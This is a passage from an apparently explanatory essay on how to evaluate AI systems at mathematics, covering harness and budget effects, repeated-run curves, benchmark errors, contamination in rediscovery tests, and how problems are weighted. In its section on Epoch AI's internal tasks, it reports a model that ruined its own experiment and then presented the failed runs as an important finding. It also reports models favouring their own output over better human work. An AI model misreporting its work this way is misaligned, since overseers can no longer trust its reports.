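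One model can get very different scores under different conditions. OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini, while Epoch AI's own test found 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power, but it didn't know the details. An evaluator therefore has to keep the harness, tools and budget constant and publish them with the score. Jiang and colleagues go further and argue that an evaluation applies to the whole versioned workflow, including any human interventions, and not to the model alone.

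A single budget gives a single point, and a curve is more informative. In October 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3 up to 32 times, and *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the number of problems it had solved at least once:

| Runs | Problems solved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85 | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% |
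| 16 | 130 | 45% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% |

The second run solved 16 problems that the first had not, and the last 16 runs together added four more. From these results, Epoch AI reasonably guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50% however many times it ran. Errors in the test probably caused some of the levelling off, though. Epoch AI later found errors in 128 of the original 300 problems in these tiers, and more runs don't help when the official answer is wrong.

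A generous time budget also doesn't help if the system stops early. Yao and colleagues gave each agent three hours per problem, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two GPT models typically stopped within about four minutes. When the harness kept resuming the session and told the agent how much time was left, GPT-6.1 Sol solved seven problems instead of two. Reporting the earlier score as the result of "three hours per problem" would have seriously understated what the model could do in that time.

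The curve costs more than the single score because 32 runs cost 32 times as much as one. Evaluators can save money by retrying only unsolved problems, but then they can't tell which successes were lucky.

### Grading novelty and exposition

A Lean proof settles correctness, but a mathematician also wants to know whether the argument is new and whether people can learn from it. First Proof's third round already scores exposition and attribution separately from correctness. Keeping these grades separate matters, as it does for problem types, because a weighted total could give a well-written wrong proof the same mark as an unreadable correct one.

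Refereeing takes the most work here, and a proof checker can reduce it. If a system submits Lean proofs for 200 problems and 20 pass the checker, assigning two referees to each proof requires 40 reports instead of 400. But nobody then reads the failed proofs, some of which may contain a good idea that the system couldn't formalise.

### Repairing and retiring problems

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, but the benchmark still had a 42% error rate, so anyone who writes a benchmark should expect errors. Epoch AI has also started to review other groups' benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in one October batch of eight, it rated one as verified and three as flawed, and the other four didn't provide enough information for a verdict. Benchmark maintainers need to set aside resources for corrections and recalculate old scores after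 each one.

Evaluators should remove problems that every strong system solves, because those problems no longer distinguish between strong systems. Removing them lowers average scores. If a system averages 65% on ten tasks and scores 100% on an eleventh, its overall average is 68%, which falls to 65% when the eleventh is removed. To compare scores across versions of the test, evaluators have to rerun some older systems on the new set. Someone also has to keep writing new problems.

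### Rediscovery tests

A rediscovery test uses problems that somebody solved after the model's training data ended, so each has a known solution that the model can't have learned from that data.

The test in *OpenFrontiers* works this way. Its main set of 50 problems contains 40 that people or AI systems solved in 2026 and ten that were still open. Seven agents tried them under three conditions:

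- closed-book, with no access to the literature
- with a search engine limited to material from before 6 January 2026, when none of the solutions existed
- with the live web

Without the web, the best agent solved seven of the 40 problems that already had solutions. With it, the best agent solved 27, but this was mostly retrieval. Of the 181 successes on the live web, 167 came from attempts that had fetched a published solution. For example, a Google DeepMind agent had already solved Erdős problem 152, and its Lean proof was public. None of the 28 attempts without the live web solved the problem, while 11 of the 14 attempts with it did.

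The closed-book results also show how much the mix of problems matters. In the closed-book and restricted-search results combined, the agents succeeded in 53 of 1,120 attempts, or 4.7%. Three problems, all of which people had solved with short constructions, account for 44 of those successes. The agents succeeded in 52% of attempts on these three problems and 0.9% on the other 37. If short constructions had made up half of the list, the same agents would have scored about 27%.

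Removing contaminated problems changes the mix again. AI systems had produced the key mathematics for more than half of the 40 solutions, and a model related to the one that found a solution may have learned from it. Yao and colleagues therefore also report each agent's results without the problems that a related model had solved. That leaves 15 problems for OpenAI's models and 30 for Anthropic's, so GPT-6.1 Sol's 4 out of 15 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's 3 out of 30 come from different sets of problems.

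These numbers probably understate what the best systems can do. The seven agents didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable, and each had three hours, while Astra took 15 and 16 hours for its two successes in the FrontierMath Erdős run.

*OpenFrontiers* still gives the system a precise statement to prove. A machine learning evaluation described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) leaves the choice of idea to the system. Agents try to invent a training technique that improves a model as much as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

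This is harder to copy in mathematics. In machine learning, any technique that improves the model counts, even if it is nothing like the one in the paper. A mathematical version could give a system the literature up to some date and ask it what to study next, but we would have no similar measurement for comparing the answers. If the test instead looked for the question people actually chose, a system that proposed an excellent question nobody had thought of would fail.

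### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed what he calls the AlphaZero Test for mathematics. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. A mathematical AlphaZero would similarly start from axioms rather than centuries of human papers, and we could see what mathematics it produced.

The test is based on a postulate about understanding, which Sarnak set out in a lecture in Bangalore in January 2025. If the postulate is wrong, according to his account quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), mathematicians would know that statements of great interest to them are true but would not be "able to understand why", and would have to rethink what mathematics is. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis put them in roughly that position, though perhaps only until people finish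 working through it.

Such a test would be difficult to score. AlphaZero's skill at chess was clear from the games it won, but a system could prove a million theorems from the axioms without producing any that interest mathematicians. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) imagines a society of AI agents that pose their own problems, prove theorems and record useful concepts, and suggests that people develop ways to score the society's progress. It counts discovering a concept as an achievement alongside solving an open problem, as mathematicians do when they judge each other.

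A strict version of the test would exclude today's language models, because their training data includes human mathematics. Running it would require training a new system without human mathematics, which makes this by far the most expensive proposal here.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

An easier way to test more than problem-solving is to give AI systems the everyday tasks of researchers. Epoch AI tried this in October with 11 tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Staff graded the results against the standard they expect of human employees.

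The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still call this a failure, because they would have rejected or revised every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. No test with an answer key would have caught this mistake, because such tests don't measure whether a model notices that an experiment has gone wrong.

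A second round in November, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, had the same overall result, with none of six models meeting the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's general index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to let a model grade this kind of test.

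Epoch AI's staff study AI and don't prove theorems for a living, so the results don't transfer directly to mathematics, but the evaluation's design does. A mathematics department could ask a system to referee a submission, suggest a thesis problem for a particular student, or find a definition that simplifies a clumsy argument, and grade the work as it would a colleague's. The main demand would be on the graders' time, and other departments couldn't easily reproduce the results.

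### Whose taste sets the weights

If an evaluator weights problems by importance, the score depends on mathematicians' taste. Most mathematicians would give more weight to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis than to a remark about an obscure sequence. But taste follows fashion, and a system could score badly because it is good at things the profession undervalues.

Leaving out the weights still involves taste, because counting every problem equally is also a weighting. If a list has 900 minor problems and 100 major ones, the minor ones determine 90% of the score, and whoever compiled the list made that choice. Thomas Bloom accepted that taste would play a part when he helped Epoch AI choose problems for another benchmark. Epoch AI quotes him as saying he expected every mathematician to look at some of them and think "why on earth did they include that?", but thought the list would be good enough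 if they also saw others that obviously belonged there.

Publishing the success rate for each type of problem largely answers the objection, because readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own. A system that is better on every type comes out ahead under any weights. Taste still affects which types and problems are included. Testing every problem in a mechanically defined class, such as all equations up to a certain length, would avoid this, but most of those problems would be uninteresting.

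The right weight for each type of problem depends on what the score is for. A mathematician who wants help with research should use weights that reflect what mathematicians care about, while someone forecasting what AI will do in engineering or cryptography should choose different ones. The evaluator must fix the weights before the first run, because anyone who already knew the results of Systems A and B could make either one win by setting the share of combinatorial problems above or below a third.
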